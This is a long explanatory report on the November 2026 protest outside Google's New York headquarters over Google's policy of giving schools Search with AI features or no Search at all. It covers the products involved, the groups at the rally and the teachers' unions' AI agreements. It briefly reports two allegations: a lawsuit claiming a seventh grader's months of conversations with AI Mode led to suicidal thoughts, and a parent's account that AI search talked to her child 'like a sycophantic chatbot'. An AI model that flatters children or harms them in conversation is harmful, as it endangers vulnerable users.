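# The November 2026 protest at Google's New York headquarters over AI in schools

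## Google's new rule for AI and Search in schools

On November 11, 2026, about 50 parents, children, educators and artists rallied outside Google's offices at 550 Washington Street in Hudson Square, Manhattan, to protest the company's handling of artificial intelligence in schools. AI Moratorium for NYC Schools, the coalition that called the rally, wants schools to stop using generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request) until its conditions are met. Eight days earlier, Google had announced that schools could either give students Google Search with its AI features or not give them Search at all.

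### Accounts, laptops and chatbots

The announcement applies only to school-issued Google accounts in K-12 education, which runs from kindergarten to the end of high school (roughly ages 5 to 18). An American school district, the local body that runs a group of public schools, can create an account for each student. The district's technology staff, whom Google calls administrators, then decide which services the student can open. Google's guide for parents and guardians includes Search among the services that administrators can switch on or off individually. The new rule does not cover a child who signs in at home with a personal account, a distinction that Ross (2026) draws for teachers in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*

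The school account gives students access to Google Classroom, where teachers post assignments and course materials, and to Google's word processor, spreadsheets and file storage. Many students use these on a Chromebook, an inexpensive laptop that runs Google's operating system and often belongs to the school.

In *Google will cut off search access for students*, a report for the Associated Press (AP), Ortutay (2026) writes that Google counts 150 million Classroom users worldwide, including students and teachers. Ortutay also calls the company by far the dominant provider of education technology to American schools. The user count covers every country and includes universities, so it doesn't show how many American children the new rule affects. Laptop figures are even weaker evidence of the rule's reach. In *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, an article in Fortune,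 Rogelberg (2026) reports that Chromebooks made up more than half of the devices going into classrooms by 2017, and that education accounted for 60% of the Chromebook's world market in 2025. The first figure is nine years old, and the second shows how much the Chromebook depends on schools rather than how widely schools use it.

Several products are called "Google's AI", and much of the confusion in November came from treating them as one product. Gemini is a chatbot that gives written replies to questions and requests a student types. It is available as a standalone app and as a tab in Classroom that Google calls Gemini in Classroom. Gemini Notebook turns documents that a teacher or student supplies into study guides, audio summaries and similar materials.

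AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Google Search. An AI Overview is a written summary that appears above the usual list of links, whether or not the student wanted one. AI Mode lets the user ask follow-up questions, much as with a chatbot. Gemini is the name of both Google's chatbot and the family of models behind it, and AI Mode also runs on models from that family, as The Next Web points out. A school can therefore turn off the Gemini chatbot and still have Gemini models generating answers to its students' searches.

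### The August switch-on

In June 2024, Google opened Gemini to American students aged 13 and over on school accounts if their administrators agreed, according to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024). A year later, *New Gemini tools for students and educators* (Kirtikar, 2025), a post on Google's blog, announced that students of all ages could use the Gemini app, again under administrators' control.

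The tab in Classroom had a separate, stricter limit. In an April 14 notice to administrators, Google (2026) still restricted it to users whom the institution had marked as 18 or over. Google (2026) removed the limit in an August 4 notice. The tab would be on by default for students of every age, starting August 10 on the web and a week later on phones. Students could select course materials and have Gemini make flashcards or practice quizzes from them, or follow a "Learn with Gemini" link from an assignment that was due soon.

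The tab appeared only where an administrator had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a condition that some later coverage left out. If a district had turned off Gemini in Classroom for students, it stayed off.

Until August, Google limited the Gemini tab in Classroom to students 18 or older. Ortutay described the limit more broadly in the AP report, writing that schools could turn on Gemini only for students in that age group. Jiang (2026), in the Education Week article *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, described it in much the same way, but added further down that some K-12 students already had limited access. Teenagers had been able to use the Gemini app on a school account since 2024, and younger children since 2025, if an administrator had approved it. The August change was therefore smaller than the AP report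 implies. Google moved a chatbot that some districts had already allowed into the page where children collect their homework, without asking those districts again.

The change still drew a quick outcry. According to Robbie Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, The New York Times reported the change on August 14, and several administrators told the paper they had learned of it only afterward. Torney heads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media group Common Sense Media, which had already rated the school version of Gemini a high risk for children. Michael Martin, a high school principal in Plymouth, Ohio, told Jiang he had found out from a news story. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, complained that schools normally have time to weigh a new tool before students get it, but this time had to decide almost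 immediately whether to prohibit it.

Google answered that it had announced the plan in a June blog post and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. Both points are true, but the months between the announcement and the August rollout were summer vacation, when fewer people in schools read company blogs. The larger part of the complaint was that a district that did nothing got the chatbot. Torney told Jiang that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission."

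Other companies had chosen differently. By Jiang's account, Microsoft's Copilot chatbot is off by default on school accounts, and districts can turn it on only for students 13 and older. Anthropic bars minors from its chatbot, Claude. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers runs on personal accounts, outside the district's system. That left Gemini as the only chatbot open to K-12 students of all ages. In September, New York City and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, set their own limits on students' use of AI.

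### What Google announced on November 3

Google gave way on the default settings for schools. Chris Phillips, the vice president who runs Google's education business, set out a new approach to controls in a company blog post, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the central passage, which covers Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search. Each product will be "entirely off" on K-12 students' school accounts until an administrator chooses to enable it. Phillips wrote that the company had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms.

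The August critics had wanted this for the three Gemini products, but the inclusion of Search, the fourth product on the list, was a surprise. Phillips said at a virtual briefing the day before the post that a school that "simply wants AI off" would have "the choice to not have Search on at all" (LA School Report, *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools*, 2026). Google would offer no version of Search without AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features. Phillips told The New York Times that this was because "Search and AI are deeply integrated," a reason critics dispute.

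Students whose school leaves Search off will see a message from the school saying that Search is not available, Phillips told the Times, according to *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026).

The starting date is less firm than some headlines suggest. In the passages Schwartz quotes, Google doesn't say which month the changes will arrive, but it promises schools more specifics beforehand, "in the coming months". McNeal and Rogelberg both write "early next year". EdSource, a California news site, gives January in an article carried by LA School Report. January 2027 is the most exact date reported, but "early 2027" is safer. Either way, no student had lost Search under the new rule when the protesters gathered on November 11.

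In the same post, Google also said it planned to add Guided Learning to Search for student accounts, starting with a pilot in selected American schools later in November. The feature, already available in the Gemini chatbot, coaches students through problems step by step and is intended not to give them the answer. When the software detects that a student wants certain kinds of homework help, such as the solution to a hard physics problem or a draft of a book report, it will show prompts for working through the task. Guided Learning is itself generative AI, so students who use it instead of AI Overviews are still using AI.

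### An administrator's three choices

Suppose an administrator has to set the new controls for a middle school where a thirteen-year-old student has a physics problem to solve and a book report to write.

The administrator can leave everything off by doing nothing. The student can still read the assignment in Classroom and write the report in Docs. Ross explains that the rule doesn't cover Classroom, Docs, Sheets or Drive. Classroom has no Gemini tab, and a student who tries Google Search sees the message from the school. The rest of the internet is still available, including other search engines if the district permits them, although Ross warns that the district would have to check each one for AI features and review its privacy practices.

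The administrator can also turn Search on and leave the Gemini products off. The student then has no chatbot, no notebook and no tab in Classroom, but can search. A query about the physics problem brings up the usual links, and an AI Overview may appear above them. The student can also open AI Mode and ask for an explanation or the solution.

Google may offer schools a milder AI setting in Search. *Accept AI or Lose Search?* (Sunny K S, 2026) describes reports of two versions of Search for early 2027, both of which include AI. One has AI Overviews and other AI features, and the other uses Guided Learning. By Ross's account, Guided Learning replaces the open-ended chat in the second version and would give students prompts and steps. Google has said that Guided Learning will be the default in Search for schools, according to LA School Report. Ross advises districts to confirm these options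 before planning around them, which seems wise because Google has published little about the settings.

The third choice is to turn everything on. The student then has all of the above plus the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and the tab in Classroom, and can have the chatbot make a quiz from the physics unit or talk through the book. This is close to what students had from August in districts that already allowed Gemini, except that an administrator has now approved each part.

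Because the controls are separate, other combinations are possible, such as Gemini Notebook alone. No combination provides search results without AI.

"Accept AI or lose Search", a summary of the policy that spread in the first days, is accurate for districts that want no generative AI in front of their students. It is misleading for districts that object to the chatbot, perhaps because their teachers have no training in it. Those districts can refuse the chatbot and keep Search, as long as they accept the AI in Search.

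Some early reports missed this. AppleInsider's *If schools turn off Google's AI, Search dies with it* (2026) said that rejecting Gemini would also cut students off from Search, which is wrong if "Gemini" means the chatbot. The Times had been more careful. Its report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026), said that schools that restrict AI "entirely" would lose Search. The AP's opening sentence said that schools would have to opt in to "artificial intelligence tools" to keep Search. That is true of the tools inside Search, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean Gemini.

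Google answered the same day in a post on X, writing that administrators could enable Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search independently of one another and that the changes meant "more choice, not less" (quoted by Rogelberg). Some read this as a retreat. By November 8, FingerLakes1.com's *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026) had explained that a school could drop the chatbot and keep Search, but that Google had not fully retreated, because AI Overviews and AI Mode stayed. Google had told the technology site Ars Technica that the clarification did not change the policy. On December 1, Merod's *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (2026) still described the choice as Search with AI or no Search at all.

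The clarification also obscured how old the problem was. Before November, The Next Web reports, Google already offered no way to disable the AI in Search without blocking Search altogether, and it had brought AI Mode to education accounts along with everyone else's. The November 3 policy changes what happens when a district does nothing. Under the old default, a district that never touched its settings had Search with the AI included. From early 2027, it will have no Google Search until an administrator turns it on and accepts the AI with it. Each district will have to approve or refuse a bundle that many may never have noticed, which is a good part of why critics saw coercion in a policy Google had presented as giving schools control.

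The Los Angeles school district has reportedly used another company's app to block AI Overviews on Google Search since its own restrictions began in September, before Google's announcement, according to Merod. Its students could keep searching with the summaries hidden, which Google's own controls do not allow.

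## The rally and the groups that joined it

Google was a new target for AI Moratorium for NYC Schools (AIM), the coalition that called the rally, which had spent most of 2026 pressing the city. Haimson's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* still invites readers to petition "Mayor-elect Mamdani", so the petition must date from the weeks before Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January. The coalition took the same request to City Hall in April and again in June. In September the mayor said the city's schools would do without most AI programs for a year, which Gould (2026), in *NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*, called a major win for the parents who opposed them. After Google's announcement on November 3, the coalition moved its protest from City Hall to the company's offices.

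### The call to Washington Street

AIM asked people to gather at Google's New York headquarters, at 550 Washington Street, at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, November 11, Veterans Day. It posted the invitation, *Tell Google* (2026), on Action Network, a website where activists post events and petitions. The building, St. John's Terminal, is a former freight terminal near the Hudson River that Google opened as its New York headquarters in 2024.

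The organizers had two new complaints. They wrote that Google had "decided to blackmail us because of our strong AI protections" by making schools choose between its AI and its search engine. Two days later, the family of a seventh grader had sued the company over the girl's months of conversations with AI Mode on her school Chromebook. The family says the conversations led to suicidal thoughts. The organizers added that AI Mode and AI Overviews came with every city student's Google account, and that Google was paying for several of the AI pilots the city planned for its high schools. They also blamed the data centers that run AI for polluting air and water and warming the planet.

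Google had announced its November 3 policy for K-12 accounts in general, not for New York in particular, so "blackmail" was a strong word for it. But AIM wants the city's schools to go without generative AI for at least two years, and under the policy that means giving up Google Search.

AIM put a reading list under the invitation. One item was an article about a Common Sense Media test in which the AI features in Google Search did children's homework every time. Another was an NBC News story about internal Google documents that described the company's work in schools as a way to create a "pipeline of future users". Other items had little to do with Google and reflected the organizers' objection to education technology as a whole: an AI reading tutor that worried parents in New Mexico, a lawsuit by California parents against the maker of the learning program i-Ready, and a $17.25 million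 settlement involving Chicago's schools and the software company PowerSchool.

### A participant with a camera

The fullest account of the afternoon is *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026), a photo essay that comics writer and photographer Greg Pak published the next day, with a few lines of text under each picture. Pak openly sides with the protesters. He puts "A.i." in quotation marks throughout, reports "fantastic vibes", and asks readers to tell the mayor to cancel the high school pilots.

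Pak also co-founded one of the groups he covers, the New York comics creators' organization Comix Action, according to a February press release from the group (Comix Action, 2026). Two people speaking on its behalf appear in the photograph at the top of his essay. He had also been close to the schools campaign for months. He took pictures at the April rally and offered the organizers a "high five" in *Photos from the Rally for an A.I. Moratorium in NYC Schools* (Pak, 2026).

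The photographs are still useful because they show several of the speakers, many of the signs and two news organizations at work. The evidence for what the speakers said is less direct, because Pak mostly paraphrases them. The list of groups that took part also comes from him.

The attendance figure of about 50 comes from Pak, who doesn't make clear whether he counted the children. Someone who wanted to inflate the crowd would probably have chosen a bigger number, and the rally had come together in about a week. Two days before the rally, the organizers wrote, "Ten parents with signs is a story. Fifty is a movement," in Four Norms' *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11*, a page for parents across the country on a site that supplies campaign materials to parents and communities. The New York rally may have reached 50 only if toddlers are included.

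Turnout is a poor measure of the campaign's support. In April the protesters had delivered a petition with more than 2,200 signatures, according to Bamberger, who covered that rally for the New York Daily News. The organizers' press release, Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall for a Moratorium* (2026), gives a lower figure of nearly 2,000 signers with a stake in the city's public schools. The figures may differ because people outside the school system could also sign.

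Pak's essay gives two surnames for a man from the AI Moratorium coalition, calling him Craig Everett in the text and Craig Garrett in a photo caption. It is unclear which is right. In the photograph, he holds up a sign quoting Mamdani's public rebuke of Google while a reporter from the radio station 1010 WINS interviews him. In another, Elyssa East of the group Distraction Free Schools speaks into a microphone from the television station ABC 7. The photographs show that both stations sent someone, but not whether either ran a story. An independent report would be the best check on Pak's account.

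### The speeches

Two politicians spoke, both through a bullhorn. David Siffert, newly elected to the State Assembly, the lower house of New York's legislature, called for regulation of AI in schools. By Pak's account, Siffert wasn't particularly troubled by the threat to withhold Search, since schools could drop Google entirely and find another search service. Pak adds that construction workers across the street were cheering and concludes that "everyone hates" AI, but the cheering is weak evidence of wider opinion.

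State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, told the crowd that he had become radicalized against educational technology when his children started school. He is promoting the New York Focus Act, a state bill to regulate screens, AI and educational technology in schools. Some protesters had also come to promote the bill, and a baby in a stroller held a sign with its web address.

Kelly Clancy spoke for the coalition. In her newsletter piece *We, the AI Resistance, are Winning*, she introduces herself as the founder of Parents for AI Caution and a member of the AI Moratorium coalition. She has three children in the city's public schools and a doctorate in political science, and she sits on the Community Education Council for District 20, through which parents advise on schools in part of Brooklyn. At the rally she talked about the seventh grader in the lawsuit and then about her own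 child. In Pak's paraphrase, the AI search in Google Classroom had provided results and also talked to the child "like a sycophantic chatbot".

That description mixes up two products. The Gemini tab in Classroom works from course materials, so a tool that both returns search results and holds a conversation sounds more like AI Mode. If Clancy's child was using AI Mode, the story supports the organizers' claim that students could reach a chatbot through Search even where the school had never given them the Gemini app. However, the story is one parent's experience, reported secondhand, and it doesn't include the child's question or the reply.

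Five days before the rally, Clancy had already gone further than asking Google to change its product, telling Gould that this was "a perfect time" to work out how to "wean ourselves off of Google". Siffert's suggestion, though it came from a guest, therefore matched the view of at least one leading member of the coalition, who saw losing Google Search as an opportunity as much as a threat. This weakens the idea that the protesters had come mainly to get Search back.

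Naomi Sacks and the comics writer Ethan Sacks spoke for Comix Action. A four-year-old girl also spoke, with Clancy holding the microphone for her, and said she didn't want AI to replace her school. Pak calls her the youngest speaker ever at one of the coalition's rallies.

Two members of Class Struggle Education Workers, whom Pak names as Clara and Grace, held signs calling for workers' control of technology. One sign denounced a "Google dictatorship", and the other called for the UFT, the city's teachers' union, to stop collaborating with "AI-tycoons".

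### The children who came

Many children attended the rally, handing out flyers and carrying handmade signs. Several signs read "No AI in my school!" and one read "Google makes you stoopid", with eyes drawn in the O's. Holding the rally on Veterans Day helped bring them there. On the page for the national protest, the Four Norms organizers noted that many students had the day off and urged parents to bring them.

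Pak captions one of these pictures "These kids get it!" Some of them may. An older child who has had AI Overviews above every search has direct experience of what the rally was about, and can have an opinion of it. A four-year-old has very little such experience, and the baby in the stroller was too young to have an opinion. The photographs show that parents of young children cared enough to spend a holiday afternoon outside an office building. They are much weaker evidence of what the city's teenagers think, and teenagers are the students whom the planned high school pilots would affect.

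Adults organized the rally. The Four Norms page describes all of the day's rallies as "parent-organized", and AIM invited New Yorkers to join "parents from across the country". Bamberger found some students at the campaign's City Hall protest in April, but she describes the crowd as parents and advocates and mentions the students alongside teachers and elected officials, so they were a minority even there.

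### The coalition and its allies

AIM is an alliance of local organizations, and its members have used several versions of its name. In *The Final Boss*, Watters describes coming across it at a public meeting held by the city's schools chancellor. About a hundred people attended, and AIM members handed out leaflets beforehand. Watters, who writes critically about educational technology and sympathizes with the campaign, noted that the police vastly outnumbered them. She writes that the coalition wants a two-year moratorium, which matches the petition and its other public appeals. Gould describes Clancy's coalition as seeking a "total ban", which is accurate about the scope but leaves out the time limit.

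The group closest to AIM is Climate Families NYC, an organization of families who campaign on climate change. AIM's web page is on the Climate Families site. The press contacts for the April rally were Clancy and someone with a Climate Families email address, and Pak thanked both groups for organizing it. The connection helps explain why an invitation to protest about search engines in schools ended by discussing data centers and global warming, since these parents see AI's electricity use as part of what schools impose on children by using AI.

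Leonie Haimson, who wrote the petition, runs Class Size Matters, which has campaigned for smaller classes in New York for years. Her petition lists the damage she believes AI can do to students' privacy, creativity and critical thinking, and to the environment. The coalition has since made a more specific demand, that the city cancel the high school pilots because students "are not guinea pigs for big tech". The demand appeared in AIM for NYC's *Rally at the PEP*, an appeal to attend a meeting of the Panel for Educational Policy, the city's school board.

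Two of the groups at Google's offices object more broadly to screens. Distraction Free Schools wants less technology in classrooms and supports the New York Focus Act. East, who gave the ABC 7 interview, carried one of its signs, "Less Distraction More Focus", and wore a T-shirt with the slogan "Keep AI out of our schools". Schools Beyond Screens is a parents' group with roots in Los Angeles. Both groups helped organize the protests nationally. AIM's invitation included a link, supplied by Schools Beyond Screens, to the article on Common Sense Media's test.

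These groups had good reason to support AIM, but a concession from Google might divide them. Offering Search without AI would resolve the coalition's most immediate complaint, but parents who object to screens would gain very little, because children would still do their schoolwork on Chromebooks and could still open YouTube where their school allows it.

The Alliance for Quality Education, best known for seeking more state money for public schools, brought political connections to the protest. Politico's *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (2026) describes it as a prominent statewide advocacy group that endorsed Mamdani, and reports that its members also attended the April rally. The mayor can dismiss a few dozen parents more easily than an organization that helped elect him, especially when he controls the school system and has already denounced Google.

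New York Communities for Change, another established organization from outside the debate over classroom technology, organizes working-class New Yorkers and is better known for campaigns on housing, wages and climate. It shares its interest in climate with Climate Families NYC, but its aims at this protest are less clear than those of the parents' groups.

Pak lists Librarians Equal Equity among the groups at the rally, but its size, membership and reasons for coming are unclear. Librarians have an obvious interest in the subject, since part of a school librarian's work is teaching students to find and judge sources, and an AI Overview answers a student's question before the student has opened any. Whether the group made this argument at the rally is unknown.

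### Why comics creators joined a schools protest

Comix Action looks out of place among these groups because its stated purposes don't mention schools. Its February press release listed them as resisting fascism, supporting colleagues in need and keeping neighbors safe. Pak (2025) called it "a new group" in December 2025, when he announced in *Comix Action Heart of Dinner bag decoration and zine/whistle distribution event* that he was a member. The February release asked artists to make drawings that might cheer up Liam Conejo Ramos, a five-year-old boy whom US immigration authorities had detained for 11 days. Ethan Sacks wrote the words for one of the drawings. In October, according to Comix Action (2026), the group helped host an online event to encourage early voting.

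The Four Norms page lists Comix Action as one of the eight organizers of the national protest on November 11, along with AIM and the two groups that campaign against screens.

Part of the explanation is that many illustrators and writers object to AI companies training their models on published work without permission or payment. *My FIREFLY books just got banned in Alberta*, a page that collects several of Pak's blog posts, reproduces an email he sent to San Diego Comic-Con when its art show was willing to display AI-generated images. He wrote that in 21 years in comics he had never seen "a more pernicious attack on the values of our industry", and he called the use of artists' work theft. AI companies reject that word and argue that training on published material is lawful. The convention banned AI images from the show after Pak and others protested.

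This grievance doesn't by itself lead to a position on schools. Training a chatbot only on work the company had paid for would remove the artists' main objection, but students could still use it to avoid writing book reports. AIM had joined the two causes in June with an open letter to Mamdani from people in creative trades, including musicians, photographers, actors and comedians. Nearly 500 people signed, according to ArtDependence's *NYC Artists, Writers, and Creatives call for a Moratorium on AI* (2026). Farfan (2026), in *Hundreds of Artists Ask NYC Mayor to Ban AI in Schools*, reported that the photographer Nan Goldin and the artist Molly Crabapple were among them. The signatories urged the mayor to "protect New York City's creative future", presenting schoolchildren as the next generation of artists. The actress and comedian Ilana Glazer joined the coalition's rally at City Hall the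 same month, according to a Daily News report carried by ArcaMax. By the time Comix Action stood outside Google, artists had been part of the campaign for at least five months.

New York's comics creators also have unusually direct links to the city's classrooms. *Holy civics! NYC schools' own comic books in the spotlight* (Gould, 2026) reports that the education department runs its own comics imprint and has published 46 titles since 2020, on subjects from the Draft Riots of 1863 to the history of hip-hop. The schedule Pak posted on his website for New York Comic Con in October 2025 included a panel on teaching with comics and a signing at the department's booth. No one at the rally is on record as giving these links as a reason for coming, but they do mean that some creators have readers in schools and would not welcome a cheap machine-made substitute there.

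### The other rallies that day

New York was one of seven cities with a protest on November 11. The Four Norms page, published two days earlier, listed six: Cambridge in Massachusetts, New York, Chicago, Boulder, Portland in Oregon, and Los Angeles, where the meeting place was Google's office in Venice. Its organizers offered to add any city where a few parents could gather near a Google office. Pak's list, written afterward, adds Durham to those six. Durham probably joined through that offer, though his list is the only evidence for a protest there. The rallies were a coordinated campaign with local variations. The Chicago invitation, *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools*, repeats whole sentences from AIM's but also mentions that Chicago's school district had reversed a planned rollout of Gemini to high school students in August after families objected. CBS News' *Protest against AI in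 schools, search block planned outside Google's Chicago office* covered that rally in advance, and Pak links to a same-day Boston Globe story about the Cambridge rally.

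## Teachers' unions and the union members at the rally

No published account of the New York rally names a union as an official participant. The attendees with the clearest tie to organized teachers came from Class Struggle Education Workers, a small socialist group. One of their signs attacked the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the city's teachers' union.

### Whether any union took part

A union can join a protest in several ways. Its governing body may endorse the event, or one of its officers may speak. An organized group of members may attend under the group's own name, without authority to commit the union. Members may also attend as individuals.

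Pak lists no union among the groups present and describes none of the speakers as a union officer, so there is no evidence of a union endorsement. He could have missed one, but the organizers of a 50-person rally would have had good reason to advertise the support of a union with 200,000 members.

Class Struggle Education Workers is the only organized group of education workers on the list. The Movement of Rank and File Educators (MORE), a caucus, or organized faction, inside the UFT, also took part in the wider campaign. In an article on the campaign, MORE describes the coalition as "comprised of MORE-UFT members and others" and complains, among other things, that AI undermines the teaching profession. Pak doesn't mention MORE, so its members may have attended the rally as part of the coalition or may not have attended.

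There is little evidence about individual union members at the rally. Pak identifies the two sign-holders, Clara and Grace, by their group but doesn't give their jobs or union. One of their two signs bore the name of Revolutionary Internationalist Youth, so one of them may be a student rather than a teacher. Some UFT members probably attended, given who belongs to the coalition, but nobody has published a count.

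No artists' or writers' union appears in the accounts either. Comix Action's stated purposes don't include bargaining with employers, and the artists behind the June open letter that ArtDependence reproduced signed as individuals. MORE reported almost a thousand signatures by the time of its article. *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes Google employees, criticized the company over AI in school searches, but this was on November 19, eight days after the rally.

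### Class Struggle Education Workers

The group is a far-left, Trotskyist current among New York's education workers, and it signs some of its publications "Class Struggle Education Workers/UFT". In a talk on its blog, the group aligns itself with the Internationalist Group, a small revolutionary party, and traces both organizations to an older party, the Spartacist League (Class Struggle Education Workers, 2025). Another talk on the blog, *It Will Take a Revolution to Defeat the Attack on Public Education* (Stamberg, 2025), contrasts "class struggle unionism" with the "social justice unionism" popular among other left-wing teachers. In the blog's introduction, the group says that both main parties are attacking public schools and that socialist revolution is the only answer.

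Its members support the UFT as an institution but oppose its leaders. The first of those talks defends the union's 1968 strikes over local control of schools but condemns Albert Shanker, then the union's leader. Class Struggle Education Workers' *Needed* (2025) faulted all three slates in that year's UFT election, including the governing Unity caucus's, for planning to improve pensions by lobbying state legislators instead of using the union's own power. The group believes much of that power lies in striking, which New York's Taylor Law forbids public employees to do. A photograph in Class Struggle Education Workers' *We Need a Class-Struggle Workers Party* (2024) shows members marching on May Day for the law's repeal.

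The sign telling the UFT to stop collaborating with "AI-tycoons" refers to the union's partnerships with AI companies. It is a call for the union to change course rather than a rejection of the union. "Workers' control of technology" is an old socialist demand that the people who work with a technology, rather than its owners or their managers, should decide whether and how it is used. In a school, presumably, teachers and other staff would decide.

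The demand differs from a moratorium, since teachers who controlled the technology might choose to keep some of it. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the afternoon, when a Democratic state senator promoted a bill to a crowd that included people who think lobbying legislators is a mistake. The two women shared the coalition's anger at Google, but there is no sign that the coalition supported their program.

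### What the unions said about Google

The UFT's national parent, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), criticized the November 3 policy. *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026), from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, quotes the AFT as saying that Google had "prioritized its business interests over the education of our children". The AFT objected to an "all-or-nothing" choice and wanted Google to work with teachers and parents on stronger privacy protections. It said the company instead "throws the baby out with the bathwater" by banning access to its tools altogether.

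That last charge is exaggerated, because Classroom and Docs stay available and an administrator can turn Search back on. But it shows that the AFT considered the tool useful and wanted Google to make it safe rather than withdraw it, while some of the protesters were happy to see it withdrawn.

The National Education Association, the other big national teachers' union, said in a statement, which Education International also quotes, that schools "should never be forced to use AI" and that educators, districts and parents should decide which tools suit their students. According to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains*, Melinda Person, president of New York State United Teachers, the statewide federation to which the UFT belongs, wrote that Google "doesn't get to hold school districts hostage". She posted this before Google issued its clarification later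 that day.

None of these reports quotes the UFT. The national and state unions broadly sided with the protesters on Google but did not join them, and their dispute with the protesters was over other companies.

### The academy and its funders

In July 2025 the AFT and the UFT launched the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products teachers might use, are paying for it through a five-year, $23 million partnership, Education Week reported in September 2026. CBS News reported at the launch that the first courses would take place at the UFT's building in Manhattan, with more centers around the country by 2030.

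The academy offers free training to all 1.8 million AFT members, according to Education International's *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025). K-12 Dive reports that the academy aims to reach more than 400,000 teachers by 2030. If it does so on its original budget, the companies will have spent less than $60 a teacher, which is a small sum for them and a cheap way to introduce themselves to a large share of the country's teachers.

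The unions said they joined the partnership because AI would reach classrooms with or without them. The UFT editorial *Taking control of AI* argues that teachers must help shape the technology so that it supports teaching and doesn't hurt the profession. In *The Race Around AI*, AFT president Randi Weingarten sounds less keen on AI than the partnership might suggest. She says the courses help teachers "not accept the inevitable but navigate it". She adds that, from what she has seen in schools, people who rely more on AI think less, and she calls for more paper and pencil and fewer screens.

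### What the Anthropic agreement binds

The academy had no binding rules for its funders when it opened. Microsoft accepted a set in September 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. The unions announced the Anthropic agreement on Tuesday, November 10, the day before the rally, and *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (Sparks, 2026) reported it that evening. Weingarten may also have promoted it "the very morning of the rally", as Pak writes.

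In its press release, AFT (2026) called the agreement legally binding and said it made safety, privacy and transparency standards enforceable in thousands of schools. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which is based on information from the AFT, sets out three main commitments:

- The company may use student data only for authorized educational purposes and may never sell it or use it for targeted advertising. Schools control how long the company keeps it.
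- Educators remain in charge of teaching and of other consequential decisions.
- The company must explain in plain language how its products work, what data they collect and where they fall short.

The contract is the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The copy that Microsoft signed is 31 pages long and sets out ten principles. The copy for Anthropic is the same version, with the same definitions and the same ban on using school data to train AI models. The terms on remedies, safety features and withdrawal described here come from Microsoft's copy.

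A company that signs may not train its models on anything that students or teachers type, upload or generate, even with names removed, apart from a narrow exception for safety and security work. When a school deletes data, the company has up to 180 days to erase it from its active systems. The bans on training and selling data continue after the contract ends.

Part of this was already Anthropic's policy. When the company launched Claude for Teachers in July, it said that it did not use the product's data for training, Education Week (2026) reported. The contract adds a way to hold the company to that promise. A district that has the terms written into its own agreement can cancel if the company commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and can sue for damages. The academy can remove the company from the list of participants and announce the removal, though usually only after giving it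 time to fix the problem.

The AFT said the standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. The contract, including Anthropic's copy, is weaker because a district has to ask for the terms before the company adds them to that district's agreement. Anthropic may have agreed to add them for existing customers without being asked, but the shared text doesn't require it.

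The standard covers products used under an agreement between a company and a school or district. Anthropic describes the free version of Claude for Teachers as a product for individual educators, and it launched a separate version for schools and districts on August 28. On a plain reading, the standard also leaves out a teacher who signs up for the free version without her district's involvement, even if she pastes in her students' essays.

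The most important limit for the protest is that the standard's definitions cover only generative AI products designed and marketed mainly for education and expressly exclude general-purpose search. Google is not a partner in the academy or one of the signatories announced so far. If it signed, the standard would probably cover the Gemini tab in Classroom, but almost certainly not AI Overviews and AI Mode, the features at the center of the rally.

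The standard would not have prevented the August switch-on either, because it lets a company activate a new feature if the company notifies schools and lets them manage the settings, as Google did.

The contract does not restrict a school's decision to use AI at any grade level, and it places no obligations on districts. It lasts two years, and a company can withdraw with 60 days' notice, but terms already written into a district's agreement still apply in that district.

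### The argument over working with AI companies

The critics' most general objection is that the partnerships make AI in classrooms look settled. When a union president appears beside an AI executive and the union then trains its members in AI, teachers who don't want to use it lose an ally. *An Uncomfortable Union*, an essay on the AFT's dealings with OpenAI, quotes Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, who argue that AI cannot be used ethically in schools at all because the models are built on plagiarized work and benefit a few powerful companies. A privacy clause would not address either of those objections.

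Others focus on the money. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) points out that the union signed its standard with Microsoft, which funds the union's academy. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical history, complains of poor disclosure. It found no AFT press release about a December 2023 partnership with Microsoft, and no record of who paid for labor leaders to attend the summits that Microsoft was to host.

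Weingarten responds that the funders have stayed out of the academy's curriculum, and Education Week (2026) reported in May that she said they had "kept their promises" on this. She is not neutral, but she also said that the companies had been slower to accept the academy's safety and privacy standards because they would have to change their products. Her admission supports both sides. It suggests that the standards require more of the companies than a public relations exercise would. It also means that the companies had the unions' endorsement for more than a year before any of them accepted binding terms, and a union that had held out for the terms first might have got them sooner.

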